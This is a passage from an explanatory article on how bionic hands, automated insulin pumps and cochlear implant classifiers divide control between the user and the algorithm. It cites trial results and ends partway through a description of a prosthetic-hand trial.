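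The laboratory has begun a home trial of a different technology, a bionic arm connected directly to the user's nerves. In September, Lerner's *From Lab to Living Room* (2026) announced that Avi Davidson had taken the arm home. He can control the hand's movements and feel how hard it presses, according to MIT Technology Review's *The next generation of bionic hands is here—and they can feel* (2026). Davidson is the ninth person to receive the implant and the first to use it independently at home. The researchers hope to learn when the arm helps in daily life and where it might fail. They plan to combine nerve connections with their intelligent fingertips, but Davidson's trial focuses on the connection and will not show how people fare with a hand that shares control of the grasp.

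One question for any home trial is whether the software should keep learning. In the 2025 experiments it did not. Trout told The Debrief that the team did not want the algorithm to change while users were still learning to control the hand, though a future version could adapt as its owner used it in more situations. Such a hand might well grasp better after a year, but each change would invalidate some of what its wearer had learned about which objects to trust it with.

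## How insulin systems divide dosing between user and algorithm

Unlike the Utah hand, some insulin systems keep adapting to their users. CamAPS FX, a phone app that controls an insulin pump, starts from the user's body weight and total daily insulin dose. It then recalculates how strongly the user responds to insulin and how long a dose stays active, as Thabit, Lim and colleagues explain in *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (2025). Users of insulin systems mostly contribute in advance, by announcing a meal or choosing a setting, and the algorithm then adjusts the dose for hours. This differs from the Utah hand, where the user and the software share control of a single movement.

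### One dosing cycle

Each cycle starts with a glucose sensor reading. Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, uses current and past readings to forecast glucose up to 30 minutes ahead (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, *The CRUMB study*, 2026). The forecast determines the dose. *Tandem T:Slim X2* (2025), a patient guide from Cambridge University Hospitals, gives the thresholds, converted here to mg/dL.

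| Forecast glucose | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Gives an automatic correction bolus once basal insulin is at its maximum |
| 160 to 180 | Increases basal insulin |
| 113 to 160 | Keeps to the basal rate in the user's settings |
| 70 to 113 | Reduces basal insulin |
| Below 70 | Stops basal insulin |

An automatic correction is 60% of the full dose that the pump calculates from the forecast. The calculation also accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses (insulin on board). The pump delivers the correction, then starts the next cycle with a new reading. CamAPS FX adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes.

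Control-IQ and CamAPS FX both use model predictive control. A mathematical model predicts how glucose will respond to insulin, and the controller uses those predictions to find the best delivery rate. *Coming of age*, a review of closed-loop systems, explains that this approach more readily accommodates slow insulin absorption and events with a lasting effect, such as meals. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which adds three terms:

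insulin rate = a × (gap between glucose and target) + b × (gap accumulated over time) + c × (speed of change)

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term. The algorithm delivers more insulin when the glucose reading is 180 and rising than when it is steady at 180.

Many algorithms of either type have a separate safety module. It may cap the delivery rate or the insulin on board, or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling.

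### What the user decides

In many hybrid closed loops, the algorithm gives basal insulin and some corrections, and the user usually has to announce meals and exercise. CUH advises Control-IQ users to switch on exercise mode 60 to 120 minutes before they start. It also advises them to turn the automation off during an illness that substantially raises their ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, because the algorithm cannot raise the dose fast enough. If glucose stays high for more than two hours despite corrections, CUH advises users to assume that the tube into the body has failed and replace it. Such rules help to calibrate trust because users can learn from them, rather than from experience, when the algorithm performs badly.

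Users also influence the algorithm through settings such as the carbohydrate ratio, which is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor, which is how far one unit lowers glucose. Current systems differ widely in which settings users can change.

| System | Glucose target, mg/dL | Other main settings open to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Beta Bionics iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | Body weight |
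| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | Carbohydrate ratio, duration of insulin action, automatic corrections on or off |
| Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150, by time of day | Carbohydrate ratio, correction factor |
| Control-IQ | A range of 113 to 160, with other ranges for sleep and exercise | Carbohydrate ratio, correction factor, basal rates, weight, total daily dose |
| CamAPS FX | 79 to 198, by half-hour | Carbohydrate ratio |
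| twiist | 87 to 180 | Carbohydrate ratio, correction factor, basal rates |
| Open-source systems | About 80 to 150 | Most of the algorithm's parameters |

A user who can change only a few settings can do little harm, but also has little recourse if the algorithm suits them badly. *Fully closed-loop systems* criticizes commercial products for a "one-size-fits-all" design. It also concedes that open-source systems have many parameters that need tuning, and that few specialists have the expertise to do it.

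Settings can also make it harder to tell whether the user or the algorithm caused a bad result. CUH recommends optimising the correction factor so that Control-IQ can act more aggressively without causing more hypoglycaemia, and warns that the right value may be much stronger than the user expects. A user who keeps a cautious value will get weak automatic corrections and may blame the algorithm for them.

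The manufacturer can also change how dosing is divided by updating the software. *Impact of Algorithmic Modifications Targeting the Meal Period* (2025) compared versions of DBLG1, another hybrid system. Median time in range was 65.3% among 269 users of an older version and 71.3% among 668 users of a newer one. The two groups were different people, which may explain part of the gap. In a second comparison, the median rose from 68.8% before a further update to 70.8% after it. A user who had learned how much to intervene at meals with the old version might keep intervening more than necessary with the new one.

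### A lunch of 60 grams

Suppose a user's carbohydrate ratio is 1 unit per 10 grams and their correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit. A lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate calls for 60 / 10 = 6 units. With these settings, every 10 grams raises glucose by about 50 mg/dL, so the lunch would raise it by about 300 mg/dL without any extra insulin. For most fast-acting insulins, CUH advises giving the bolus 10 to 15 minutes before eating.

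Suppose the user forgets the bolus. Control-IQ cannot respond until the sensor readings start to rise. Half an hour into the meal, basal insulin has reached its maximum and the forecast is 230 mg/dL. Automatic corrections aim for 110 mg/dL, so the full correction would be (230 − 110) / 50 = 2.4 units. Control-IQ gives 60% of that, or 1.44 units, less an allowance for insulin on board. This is about a quarter of the insulin the lunch required, and Control-IQ cannot give another automatic correction for an hour.

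If the user remembers within 30 minutes, CUH advises a bolus for the whole meal, here 6 units. Between 30 and 60 minutes, the user should enter half the carbohydrate and get 3 units. After an hour, they should only correct the current glucose level. By then the algorithm has responded to the rise, and adding a full meal bolus could cause hypoglycaemia.

Thabit and colleagues tested a missed bolus for a meal of this size. Eighteen adults using CamAPS FX each spent two eight-hour days in a research unit, one with standard insulin and one with an ultra-rapid version, and each day ate 60 grams of carbohydrate without a bolus. Among the 17 people analysed, glucose was in range for only 19% of the next four hours with standard insulin and 23% with ultra-rapid. It was above 250 mg/dL for 45% of the time with standard insulin and 33% with ultra-rapid. Neither difference was statistically significant,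 and nobody needed treatment for low glucose. The test was hard for the algorithm because average glucose was already about 160 mg/dL when the session began, and the algorithm had run for only two hours before the meal.

Smaller meals cause fewer problems. Lo Presti and colleagues had 20 adolescents who used either Control-IQ or the 780G eat breakfasts at home with about 30 grams of carbohydrate, six with a bolus and six without.

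| Four hours after breakfast | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak, mg/dL | 182 | 226 |
| Time in range | 82.9% | 66.8% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.5% | 0.4% |

After four hours, glucose was close to its starting level whether or not the user announced the meal. Announcing it gave better control overall but led to more time below range, so the user's dose carries a risk of low glucose.

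The 780G did better than Control-IQ when users did not announce the meal. Two hours after breakfast, glucose had risen by 56 mg/dL in 780G users and by 87 mg/dL in Control-IQ users. This is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because each group had only ten people, all using their own devices, and the two groups wore different sensors.

### Why the algorithm cannot catch up

*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* calls the delayed action of insulin the main difficulty for these algorithms, and puts the peak at roughly 90 minutes after a dose. A bolus given 15 minutes before lunch therefore peaks about 75 minutes after the first bite, while a correction given half an hour into the meal peaks at about 120 minutes. In the study by Lo Presti and colleagues, glucose peaked an average of 86 minutes after the start of an unannounced breakfast, so much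 of a late correction acts when glucose is already falling. If the algorithm delivered all the missing insulin that late, it could turn a high reading at two o'clock into a dangerously low one at five. The sensor adds a further delay because it measures glucose under the skin, where changes appear later than in the blood.

Dose limits restrict the algorithm further, because a rising glucose reading may come from a faulty sensor rather than a meal. Suppose the user in the example has eaten nothing and has a steady glucose of 150 mg/dL, but the sensor wrongly shows a steep rise. A correction limited to 1.44 units would lower glucose by 72, to 78 mg/dL, which is still in range. Six units would be enough to lower it by 300, twice the user's actual level. If the rise does come from lunch, the same limit leaves the user about 4.5 units short. Raising the limit therefore helps with unannounced meals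 but makes sensor faults more dangerous.

Better information eases this conflict. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) builds on a safety layer that limits insulin on board to keep the controller from delivering too much insulin. An earlier method set those limits for a 60-gram meal. The new method adjusts them throughout the day, with one strategy for fasting and another for the hours after eating. Announcing a meal also gives the controller better information, which gets insulin into the body early and justifies a dose that would be too risky based on sensor readings alone.

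Open-source systems based on the OpenAPS algorithm use a partial substitute. When glucose rises unexpectedly, they give a series of very small boluses while reducing basal insulin, so the user receives some insulin earlier than planned. If the rise stops, the algorithm can withhold the next small bolus. *Fully closed-loop systems* explains that this requires fast reactions in both directions, along with safety parameters for sensor noise and for rises unrelated to food.

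### When the user sets the goal

Users of CamAPS FX choose a target glucose level, and the algorithm sets the doses. The default target is 5.8 mmol/L, or 104.5 mg/dL. Users can set it anywhere from 4.4 to 11.0 mmol/L (79 to 198 mg/dL), with a different value for each half-hour of the day.

Fattah, Boughton and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Applying Personal Glucose Targets in a Closed-Loop System*, analysed 18,484 days of data from 185 people in five randomised trials. They grouped the days into bands by average glucose target and compared each band with the one containing the default. Users had a target outside the default band on 20.3% of days, and more than 95% of the customised targets were higher than the default. Children aged one to seven had personal targets most often, on over a quarter of days, followed by adults aged 60 and over. Older children and adolescents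 had them on fewer than a tenth of days.

| Average target, mg/dL | Change in time below 70 | Change in time above 180 | Change in time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 to 126 | −1.85 points | +5.1 points | −3.2 points |
| 126 to 135 | −2.68 points | +13.5 points | −10.8 points |

In the lower of these bands, each minute of low glucose avoided meant nearly three extra minutes of high glucose. In the higher band, it meant five. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is for the person, which the sensor cannot measure. The parents of a toddler who cannot say that they feel unwell may reasonably accept more high glucose to avoid a low than an adult who always notices lows would. This is a sensible way to share control, because the user judges the harm and the algorithm does the calculation.

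Average glucose can be well above the target, however. On days in the default band, it was 146 mg/dL, about 40 above the default target. Results in the next band up, 108 to 117 mg/dL, did not differ significantly from the default, and Fattah and colleagues suggest that a change of more than 18 mg/dL may be needed to make a clinical difference. A user who raises the target by 5 mg/dL and sees no effect could easily conclude that the setting does nothing.

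People chose their own targets, so these figures do not prove that the targets caused the differences. Those who are prone to lows may well set higher targets, in which case the comparison understates how much higher targets protect against lows. Only 19 people contributed to the 117–126 band and 7 to the one above. Roman Hovorka, who designed the algorithm and helped to design the analysis, is a director of the company behind the app.

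Most adults in the first trial of MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm also preferred caution. The algorithm accepts a glucose target as low as 90 mg/dL, but according to Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, most of the 24 participants kept a target of 100 and a few chose a higher one.

### Systems that need no meal announcement

A fully closed system has to handle every meal without an announcement from the user, but researchers have disagreed about how much else it must do by itself. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that a consensus framework led by the charity Breakthrough T1D settled in October 2026 on not requiring users to announce meals or activity. Even the framework's lowest class requires glucose to be between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than half the day, which roughly equals 70% time in range, and below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the day. The framework gives equal weight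 to users' own reports. Trials must show a meaningful improvement in distress and quality of life among people who start with poor scores, without worsening either for the rest.

In January 2026, no commercial system had clearance for use without meal announcements, according to *Fully closed-loop systems*. By June, MiniMed had enrolled about half the participants for its pivotal trial, MedTech Dive reported.

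Two trials kept the algorithm the same, which isolates the effect of dropping meal announcements. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, put adults on an open-source system for 12 weeks and then randomised 73 of them to stop or continue announcing meals for another 12. Time in range at the end was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower for those who stopped, or about half an hour a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 better. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose meals would have been easier for the algorithm to handle.

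Vivera's trial found a larger loss. Its 24 participants spent three weeks under each of three conditions. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they announced meals as they chose. The drop of 8.5 points from full announcement to none is about two hours a day, or 40 minutes per meal for someone who eats three. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2 to 0.3% throughout. Participants' time in range on the 780G was already about 83%, so it had further to fall than most users'. Adults on commercial hybrid systems averaged 70.8% in *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies.

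People with poorer glucose control may benefit from full automation. The CLEAR trial, described in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, recruited 26 adults whose average glucose over recent months was well above recommended levels. Each used a fully closed version of CamAPS for eight weeks and their usual pump, without automation, for another eight. Thabit and colleagues report that glucose was in range 50.0% of the time with the closed loop and 36.2% without it, a large improvement that still left glucose out of range half the time. Participants could still change the glucose target or use a "Boost" function to increase insulin delivery temporarily.

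In FCL@Home, a trial published in December 2025, people aged 14 to 60 used a fully closed system for 12 days, the first five under supervision. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports that time in range was about 6 percentage points higher than with their usual care, which was a hybrid system for some and a pump without automation for others. Most of the gain came at night. During 82 supervised exercise sessions, participants had to stop 16 times to take sugar for low glucose.

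The reduction in burden when users stop announcing meals is much less certain than the loss of glucose control. FCL@Home participants needed no manual boluses, but some reported less control and flexibility and a lower quality of life. Vivera's trial did not measure burden. The clearest report of time saved is in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, which covers 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. Most said they spent less time managing their condition with a fully closed system. They had been using conventional insulin therapy, so their answers do not show how much time users of a hybrid system would save by giving up meal announcements.

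Users may be able to avoid much of the burden without full automation. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, 43 people aged 12 to 20 completed three months of counting carbohydrates and three months of choosing from a few personalised meal sizes. Time in range was 70.7% with counting and 69.9% with the preset sizes. At least on that system, the algorithm needed users to announce meals and their approximate size, but precise counting added very little.

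A fully closed system can still let users announce meals. The October consensus allows for the possibility that some people may still want to bolus for meals, according to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026). The user can then apply the decision rule to each meal. They might announce a large plate of pasta, where a late response would do more harm, and leave a small snack to the algorithm.

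## How cochlear implants choose sound settings for the listener

Cochlear implant users have fewer ways to give their device information than users of automated insulin systems, who can enter details of a meal. Implant users can select a program and, on some models, a listening direction, but many never do either. A scene classifier selects for them, based only on the incoming sound.

### From microphone to electrode

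A sound processor's omnidirectional setting picks up sound equally from all around. Its directional setting, or beamformer, combines the microphone signals to keep sound from the front strong and weaken sound from elsewhere. An adaptive beamformer keeps adjusting this pattern to cancel as much noise as it can. Noise reduction removes some of the remaining noise. *Improved performance with automatic sound management 3 in the MED-EL SONNET 2* (Kurz, Rak and Hagen, 2022) describes one noise reduction algorithm for steady sounds, such as ventilation, and another for short bursts, such as a slamming door.

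The processor then divides the sound into frequency bands and converts the energy in each band into electrical pulses. An array of electrodes in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, delivers these pulses to the auditory nerve. A scene classifier adjusts the earlier steps, microphone direction and noise reduction. The later steps can only encode the sound that remains, so if the directional microphones weaken a voice, the nerve also receives a weaker signal for that voice.

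The classifier in the Nucleus 6, a processor made by the company Cochlear, measures features such as the sound's level, frequency spectrum and modulation (how its loudness rises and falls). A decision tree then runs a series of tests on those features to assign the sound to one of six classes. *Ecological Momentary Assessment to Obtain Signal Processing Technology Preference* explains that the developers trained the tree on recordings that people had labelled. AutoSense OS, the classifier in some Advanced Bionics processors, analyses the sound every 0.4 seconds, according to *App-Based Self-Adjustment* (2024). It has seven classes, including one for speech in a car and one for echoing rooms.

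The same class can lead to different settings on MED-EL's SONNET 2 processor, depending on whether its automatic mode is set to mild or strong. Kurz and colleagues describe the two modes as follows.

| Class | Mild mode (the default) | Strong mode |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microphone imitates the outer ear; mild reduction of steady noise | Adaptive beamformer; strong reduction of steady noise |
| Speech in noise, or noise alone | Microphone imitates the outer ear; mild reduction of steady noise and bursts | Adaptive beamformer; strong reduction of steady noise and bursts |
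| Music | Microphone imitates the outer ear; no noise reduction | Omnidirectional microphone; no noise reduction |
| Quiet | Keeps the previous settings | Keeps the previous settings |

The mild mode never changes the microphone's direction. According to *Interleaved Acoustic Environments*, the Nucleus 6 uses its standard microphone mode for speech, quiet and music, a narrower fixed beam for noise, and an adaptive beamformer only for speech in noise. A listener who switches to another brand, or from mild to strong, may therefore have to relearn when the device will weaken a voice from behind. The SONNET 2's rule for quiet can also surprise people, because someone who walks from a noisy café into a silent room keeps the café's settings until the classifier detects something other than quiet.

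### Leaving the choice to the user

*Manual switching between programs intended for specific real-life listening environments* (de Graaff, Huysmans and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people choose programs for themselves. Fifteen adults, aged 69 on average, received two manual programs, one for quiet and one for noise, and a setting that switched automatically. The study periods lasted three weeks, and participants had an extensive counselling session. They recognised speech in noise significantly better with the noise program than with the quiet one, and in the laboratory they classified about four in five listening environments correctly. But in daily life they switched between the manual programs less than once a day on average, and the processor was in the intended program only 60% of the time.

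The 60% figure is an imperfect measure of how well users chose programs, because the researchers took the listening environments from the processor's own log and so judged users against its classifier. Some of the mismatches may have been the classifier's errors, or cases where a user had good reason to prefer the other program. The figure could also make users look better at choosing than they are, because a processor left permanently in the quiet program counts as correctly set whenever the room is quiet.

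Even so, something other than ignorance probably stops people who can classify most scenes from switching more often, and the decision rule suggests that it is effort. Each new scene requires the effort E of choosing a program again, perhaps in the middle of a conversation, and the benefit may last only a few minutes. In *Enhancing speech perception in challenging acoustic scenarios for cochlear implant users*, Buechner, Bardt and colleagues (2024) asked 20 adults how often they switched programs. Eight never did, five did weekly or monthly, and seven did daily. Before the study began, 15 of the 20 preferred an automatic program.

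People may switch more readily between programs they have made themselves. In *App-Based Self-Adjustment*, 15 implant users spent six months with a phone app that let them adjust their sound and save the result as a program. They made most of their adjustments early on but kept returning to their saved programs. However, all of them already used smartphones daily, and two who had only ever used the automatic program left early because they saw no benefit.

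Manual control can also leave a device's most effective feature unused. *Evaluating the Clinical- and Cost-Effectiveness of Cochlear Implant Sound Processor Upgrades* found the largest gains in speech understanding with ForwardFocus, which reduces noise from behind during face-to-face conversation. Users had to switch it on themselves, so those who seldom change programs may get little of that benefit. In a care protocol, Cochlear now suggests that clinicians consider enabling either an automatic or a manual version of ForwardFocus.

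### Speech in noise with the classifier on and off

Most trials of classifiers measure the speech reception threshold, usually the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener understands half the words. At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong. Lower thresholds are better, and a 3 dB improvement means the listener can cope with about twice as much noise power.

*Interleaved Acoustic Environments* tested 16 adults with one implant and 16 with two. Earlier trials had tested one listening environment after another, but this one changed the environment every few sentences, so the classifier had to keep adapting. Compared with the standard microphone mode, the classifier improved thresholds by an average of 2.4 dB for people with one implant and 1.3 dB for people with two, though the gain depended heavily on the environment.

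| Simulated environment | Class assigned in a pretest | Gain with one implant | Gain with two implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady noise from one point, no echo | Speech in noise at the ear nearer the noise; speech at the other | 4.2 dB | 4.1 dB |
| Steady noise from one point, with echo | Speech in noise | 2.9 dB | 2.6 dB |
| Fluctuating noise from four points, no echo | Speech | −0.2 dB (not significant) | 1.0 dB (not significant) |
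| Fluctuating noise from four points, with echo | Speech in noise | 2.7 dB | 0.6 dB (not significant) |

In the third environment, the classifier failed to detect the noise and kept the standard microphone mode, which probably explains why it did not help. With this kind of error, users miss a benefit but are no worse off than with a fixed standard setting. However, the researchers read the classifier's output from a remote control during a pretest with one wearer and did not record it during the trial.

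In the first environment, the two processors of a person with two implants classified the sound differently. The gain was as large as with one implant, but mismatched settings could distort the differences between the ears that help people locate sounds. *Interleaved Acoustic Environments* therefore notes that someone who stays in one noisy place may do better choosing the speech-in-noise program by hand.

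Buechner and colleagues found larger gains with AutoSense OS: 5.0 dB for ten people with two implants and 4.8 dB for ten with an implant and a hearing aid. But they compared it with an omnidirectional microphone, which is easier to outperform than the directional mode in *Interleaved Acoustic Environments*. Speech in the test always came from the front, where a directional microphone helps most, and one author worked for the manufacturer.

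In trials, benefits from noise reduction can also be mistaken for benefits from the classifier. *Interleaved Acoustic Environments* notes that the gains of 3.5 to 3.9 dB reported in *Clinical evaluation of the Nucleus 6 cochlear implant system* (2014) were measured with an extra noise-reduction algorithm turned on together with the classifier. Kurz and colleagues separated the two in 20 adults. With speech from the front and steady noise from four directions, all four new configurations of the SONNET 2 improved thresholds by 1.26 to 2.55 dB, including two that had no classifier and simply left noise reduction on. The case for a classifier in constant noise is therefore weaker than the gains reported in 2014 suggest. It is stronger for people who move between noise, conversation and music, because no fixed setting suits all three.

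The classifier also helps children in the laboratory, but the benefit is less clear at home. Ching, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of automatic auditory scene classification on speech perception in noise*, tested 25 school-aged children, whose average threshold improved from 0.5 dB without the classifier to −4.1 dB with it. In a second study, 18 children and their parents gave similar ratings to everyday listening with and without it. One possible reason is that speech and noise came from different directions in the laboratory test, which suits a directional microphone, while friends and relatives speak from all sides. Questionnaires may also be too coarse to detect a real benefit. Ching and colleagues take the absence of any perceived harm as support for using the classifier in young children, but a study this small could have missed harm as easily as benefit.

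*Evaluation of the Automatic Classifier AutoSense Sky OS* (2025) tested the children's version of AutoSense directly for such harm. In a double-blind comparison with an omnidirectional microphone, 12 children aged 7 to 16 were tested in a virtual classroom created with a virtual-reality headset and 12 loudspeakers. The classifier switched to its directional mode, and the children understood speech from the front significantly better but were significantly worse at detecting and identifying sounds from all directions. After trying both settings at home, eight of the 12 preferred the classifier on. Some of the others preferred it off because, with it on, they had more trouble locating sounds and understanding speech from behind.

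### Different listeners in the same scene

A classifier that gives everyone the same settings in a given scene relies on the scene to predict what people want. *Ecological Momentary Assessment to Obtain Signal Processing Technology Preference* tested whether it does. For two weeks, 11 adults carried a remote control with two programs, labelled only "1" and "2". One program used an adaptive beamformer and the other ForwardFocus. In real situations, participants switched between the programs and pressed a button to vote for the one they preferred. The processor's classifier recorded the scene but did not change the settings.

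The participants cast 205 votes. Two people consistently preferred ForwardFocus, three changed their preference with the scene, and six had no conclusive preference. Across the group, the scene had no significant effect on the votes (p = 0.19), but votes differed significantly between people (p < 0.001).

This result is evidence against using a single rule for everyone, but the study was too small to show that scenes don't matter. Four of the six people without a conclusive preference had voted less than once a day, so they may have had preferences that their votes were too few to reveal. Both programs also suppressed noise from behind, so the votes show which kind of suppression people liked, but little about when a classifier should turn suppression on.

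The listeners in *App-Based Self-Adjustment* also differed widely in the bass, treble and volume settings they chose, and these settings were not strongly related to the scene. Users made 479 adjustments and had to rate each one they saved. They judged about 40% better than the previous setting, 33% neither better nor worse, and 25% worse. These ratings describe how the sound seemed to users, who might have preferred a setting but understood fewer words with it.

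Implant users also spend their days in different places. *A Multicenter Clinical Evaluation of Data Logging in Cochlear Implant Recipients* (2017) analysed usage logs from 1,366 recipients of all ages. Exposure to noisy environments differed between age groups, especially between the youngest and the oldest, although loudness levels were similar. A default that works well for a retired person at home may therefore work less well for a child at school.

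### Whom the listener wants to hear

Even a classifier that labelled every scene correctly would not detect what the listener is attending to. *Is there evidence for the added value and correct use* (2017) calls this the listening situation and distinguishes it from the listening environment, which is the sound in the room. The review looked for studies of hearing aids and implants, but only hearing-aid studies met its criteria. When a person at a dinner turns their attention from someone across the table to a neighbour, the sound in the room stays the same, but the best microphone setting may change.

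A little algebra shows why this matters. Let f be the share of the speech a listener wants to hear that comes from the front. Let G be the benefit of a directional microphone for that speech, and L the loss it causes for wanted speech from elsewhere. The directional setting is better when

fG > (1 − f)L,

which rearranges to

f > L / (G + L).

Suppose L is twice G, because missing a remark is worse than straining to follow one. The directional setting is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the wanted speech comes from the front. A pupil may well meet that condition when listening to a teacher, but may not when doing group work in an equally noisy classroom. The classifier can measure the noise in both cases, but f depends on what the pupil is trying to do.

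Some processors also try to estimate the direction of the speech. The Advanced Bionics system that Buechner and colleagues tested checks for speech from the front, back, left and right, and automatically focuses on the direction it comes from. In an earlier version, the user chose the direction. The test used speech from one direction at a time, with noise from all around, and included an introductory sentence of about 20 seconds so that the system had time to find the speech. When several people talk at once, as at a family dinner, detecting speech does not show which of them the listener wants to hear.

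A directional microphone can work well for a listener who turns towards each new speaker, but the listener first has to notice that someone behind them has spoken. Spatial hearing normally helps with this, because people use it to direct their attention. Picinali, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing spatial hearing with cochlear implants*, argue that implant research has largely neglected it.

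### A wrong setting or a difficult room

When an implant user can't follow a conversation, the cause may be the classifier or the room. *Interleaved Acoustic Environments* found that the two can have similar effects. For people with one implant listening in steady noise, adding echo worsened the threshold by 4.8 dB when the classifier was off, and turning the classifier off worsened it by 4.2 dB when there was no echo. In both cases, the listener would notice only that speech was harder to follow. These users also needed a signal-to-noise ratio about 13 dB higher than listeners with normal hearing. Trouble following a conversation in a restaurant is therefore weak evidence that the setting is wrong.

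A Nucleus 6 remote control displays the current class, so a user can check whether the processor has detected noise. AutoSense OS changes settings gradually to avoid startling the user, as Buechner and colleagues explain, but this also removes an audible sign that something has changed. Users can compare programs themselves, but this takes some attention away from the conversation and may not give a clear answer. Some children in the AutoSense trial noticed no difference between the settings in daily life.

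This makes it hard for users to learn when to trust a classifier. There is no direct evidence on whether they do learn, because none of these implant trials measured trust or tested whether users overruled the classifier when it was wrong. *Conversion of adult Nucleus® 5 cochlear implant users to the Nucleus® 6* (2014) studied acceptance, and people can accept a new processor without knowing where its classifier fails. *App-Based Self-Adjustment* comes a little closer to measuring trust. Its participants adjusted their sound more often in speech with background noise than expected from the time they spent there. They may have trusted the automatic settings less there, or just cared more about understanding what people said.

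Usage logs alone cannot settle the matter, because the classifier assigns their scene labels. *Cochlear implant datalogging accurately characterizes children’s ‘auditory scenes’* (2020) supports the accuracy of those labels, but in only seven children, whose average age was about three. Clinics use logs to identify unsuitable program choices, according to *Cochlear implant microphone check using data logging*. But a parent who keeps an omnidirectional program in a noisy kitchen may be listening for a child in the next room, and the log would show only a noisy scene and a program that seems unsuited to it.

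*Is there evidence for the added value and correct use* covers three studies of automatic switching in hearing aids, which offer some indirect evidence. In these studies, 75 to 89% of users were satisfied with automatic switching. In one, users kept the automatic mode on 70% of the time and switched by remote control the rest of the time. In another, users preferred to switch manually in group conversations, where some wanted to focus on one speaker and others wanted to hear the whole group. This suggests that some people learn where automatic switching works badly for them. But the studies date from 2001 to 2004, and implant users often have more severe hearing loss, which may make it harder for them to notice what the device has removed.

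## How users overrule a device, openly or with false inputs

An implant user who dislikes the classifier's choice can select another program, and a poor choice does little harm because they can change it again. A hand closing on the wrong object or a pump giving too little insulin is harder to overrule. Both devices may offer an override, a user action that stops, replaces or reverses what the device is doing, but it can be slow, tiring or limited. Some people therefore use a workaround, an indirect way to change the device's behaviour, such as entering a made-up meal into an insulin pump.

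### Where an override can fail

To override a device, the user has to notice the error and reach the control. The device has to recognise the command, and the command has to take effect before the error does harm. Afterwards, control has to return to the device at the right moment.

Cochlear implant users have the most trouble noticing errors, because they hear only processed sound. Users of insulin systems can see a sensor reading, but it lags when glucose changes quickly. For *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026) interviewed five adults who used the MiniMed 780G and exercised regularly. One described a sensor reading of just over 216 mg/dL during exercise when a fingerprick test showed 270.

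Another participant went skiing at 20 degrees below zero and could not take the pump out from under their clothes. Several of the five could see their glucose only on the pump, so being unable to reach it kept them from noticing a problem as well as correcting it. Users of a prosthetic hand may be unable to reach the control because their other hand is full.

A device can also fail to recognise a command, or carry out only part of it. For example, a prosthetic hand that blends user and software control in a fixed ratio may stop short of the position the user wants. Dose limits on insulin pumps can have the same effect.

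When users must act to overrule a device depends on the device. An object dropped by a prosthetic hand from one metre hits the floor in less than half a second, so no gesture can save it. Users of automated insulin systems have to prepare for exercise one to two hours ahead. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes associations, also suggests this lead time for CamAPS FX. One of the Norwegian interviewees objected that when visiting someone, "you don't plan to bike home in an hour".

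If the software takes back control too early, it may repeat its mistake, as it did when Mouchoux and colleagues' prosthesis turned the wrist back to the wrong angle. The user loses the benefit of the automation when control returns too late. For example, someone who switches a pump to manual mode for a run and forgets to switch it back will sleep without automatic dose adjustments.

Small failure rates add up over these steps. Suppose a user notices 90% of errors and reaches the control in 95% of those cases, the device recognises 95% of the commands, and 90% of recognised commands take effect in time. The override then corrects

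0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.73

of the errors. More than a quarter go uncorrected, although no step fails more than one time in ten.

### A hand that opens when the elbow flaps

Camera-based hands usually treat a nearby surface as a sign that the user wants to let go. This makes it hard to release an object in mid-air, such as when passing someone a bottle. Zaman and colleagues therefore added a motion sensor so that the user could trigger the hand with a gesture. Their software searches roughly the last four seconds of movement for the sharp peaks and dips of a deliberate gesture. Its threshold adapts to how much the arm has been moving, which is meant to keep ordinary movements from triggering the hand.

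Fifteen people tried three gestures. The elbow flap and a shoulder shrug each worked about 95% of the time, and a wrist shake worked 88% of the time. Ten liked the elbow flap best, but four chose the wrist shake despite its lower reliability. Some found the sensor natural to wear on the wrist, and one compared it to a watch. The man with a limb difference had to exaggerate the wrist shake before the software detected it. He preferred a fourth gesture, turning his forearm, because it was quick and small. The success rates cover only intended gestures, so they do not measure how often the hand would open by accident, for example while its wearer was putting on a coat.

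The same gesture closes an open hand and opens a closed one. A user who thinks the sensor has missed a gesture may repeat it and undo the first command. Zaman and colleagues plan to add lights and vibration to confirm that the software has detected the gesture.

Twelve of the fifteen, including the man with a limb difference, then compared the autonomous mode with the manual mode and the hybrid mode, in which the user triggers only the release. Each person did 30 trials per mode with a sponge ball, a box of screws and a full mustard bottle. A trial counted as a success if the hand did the right thing on the first attempt.

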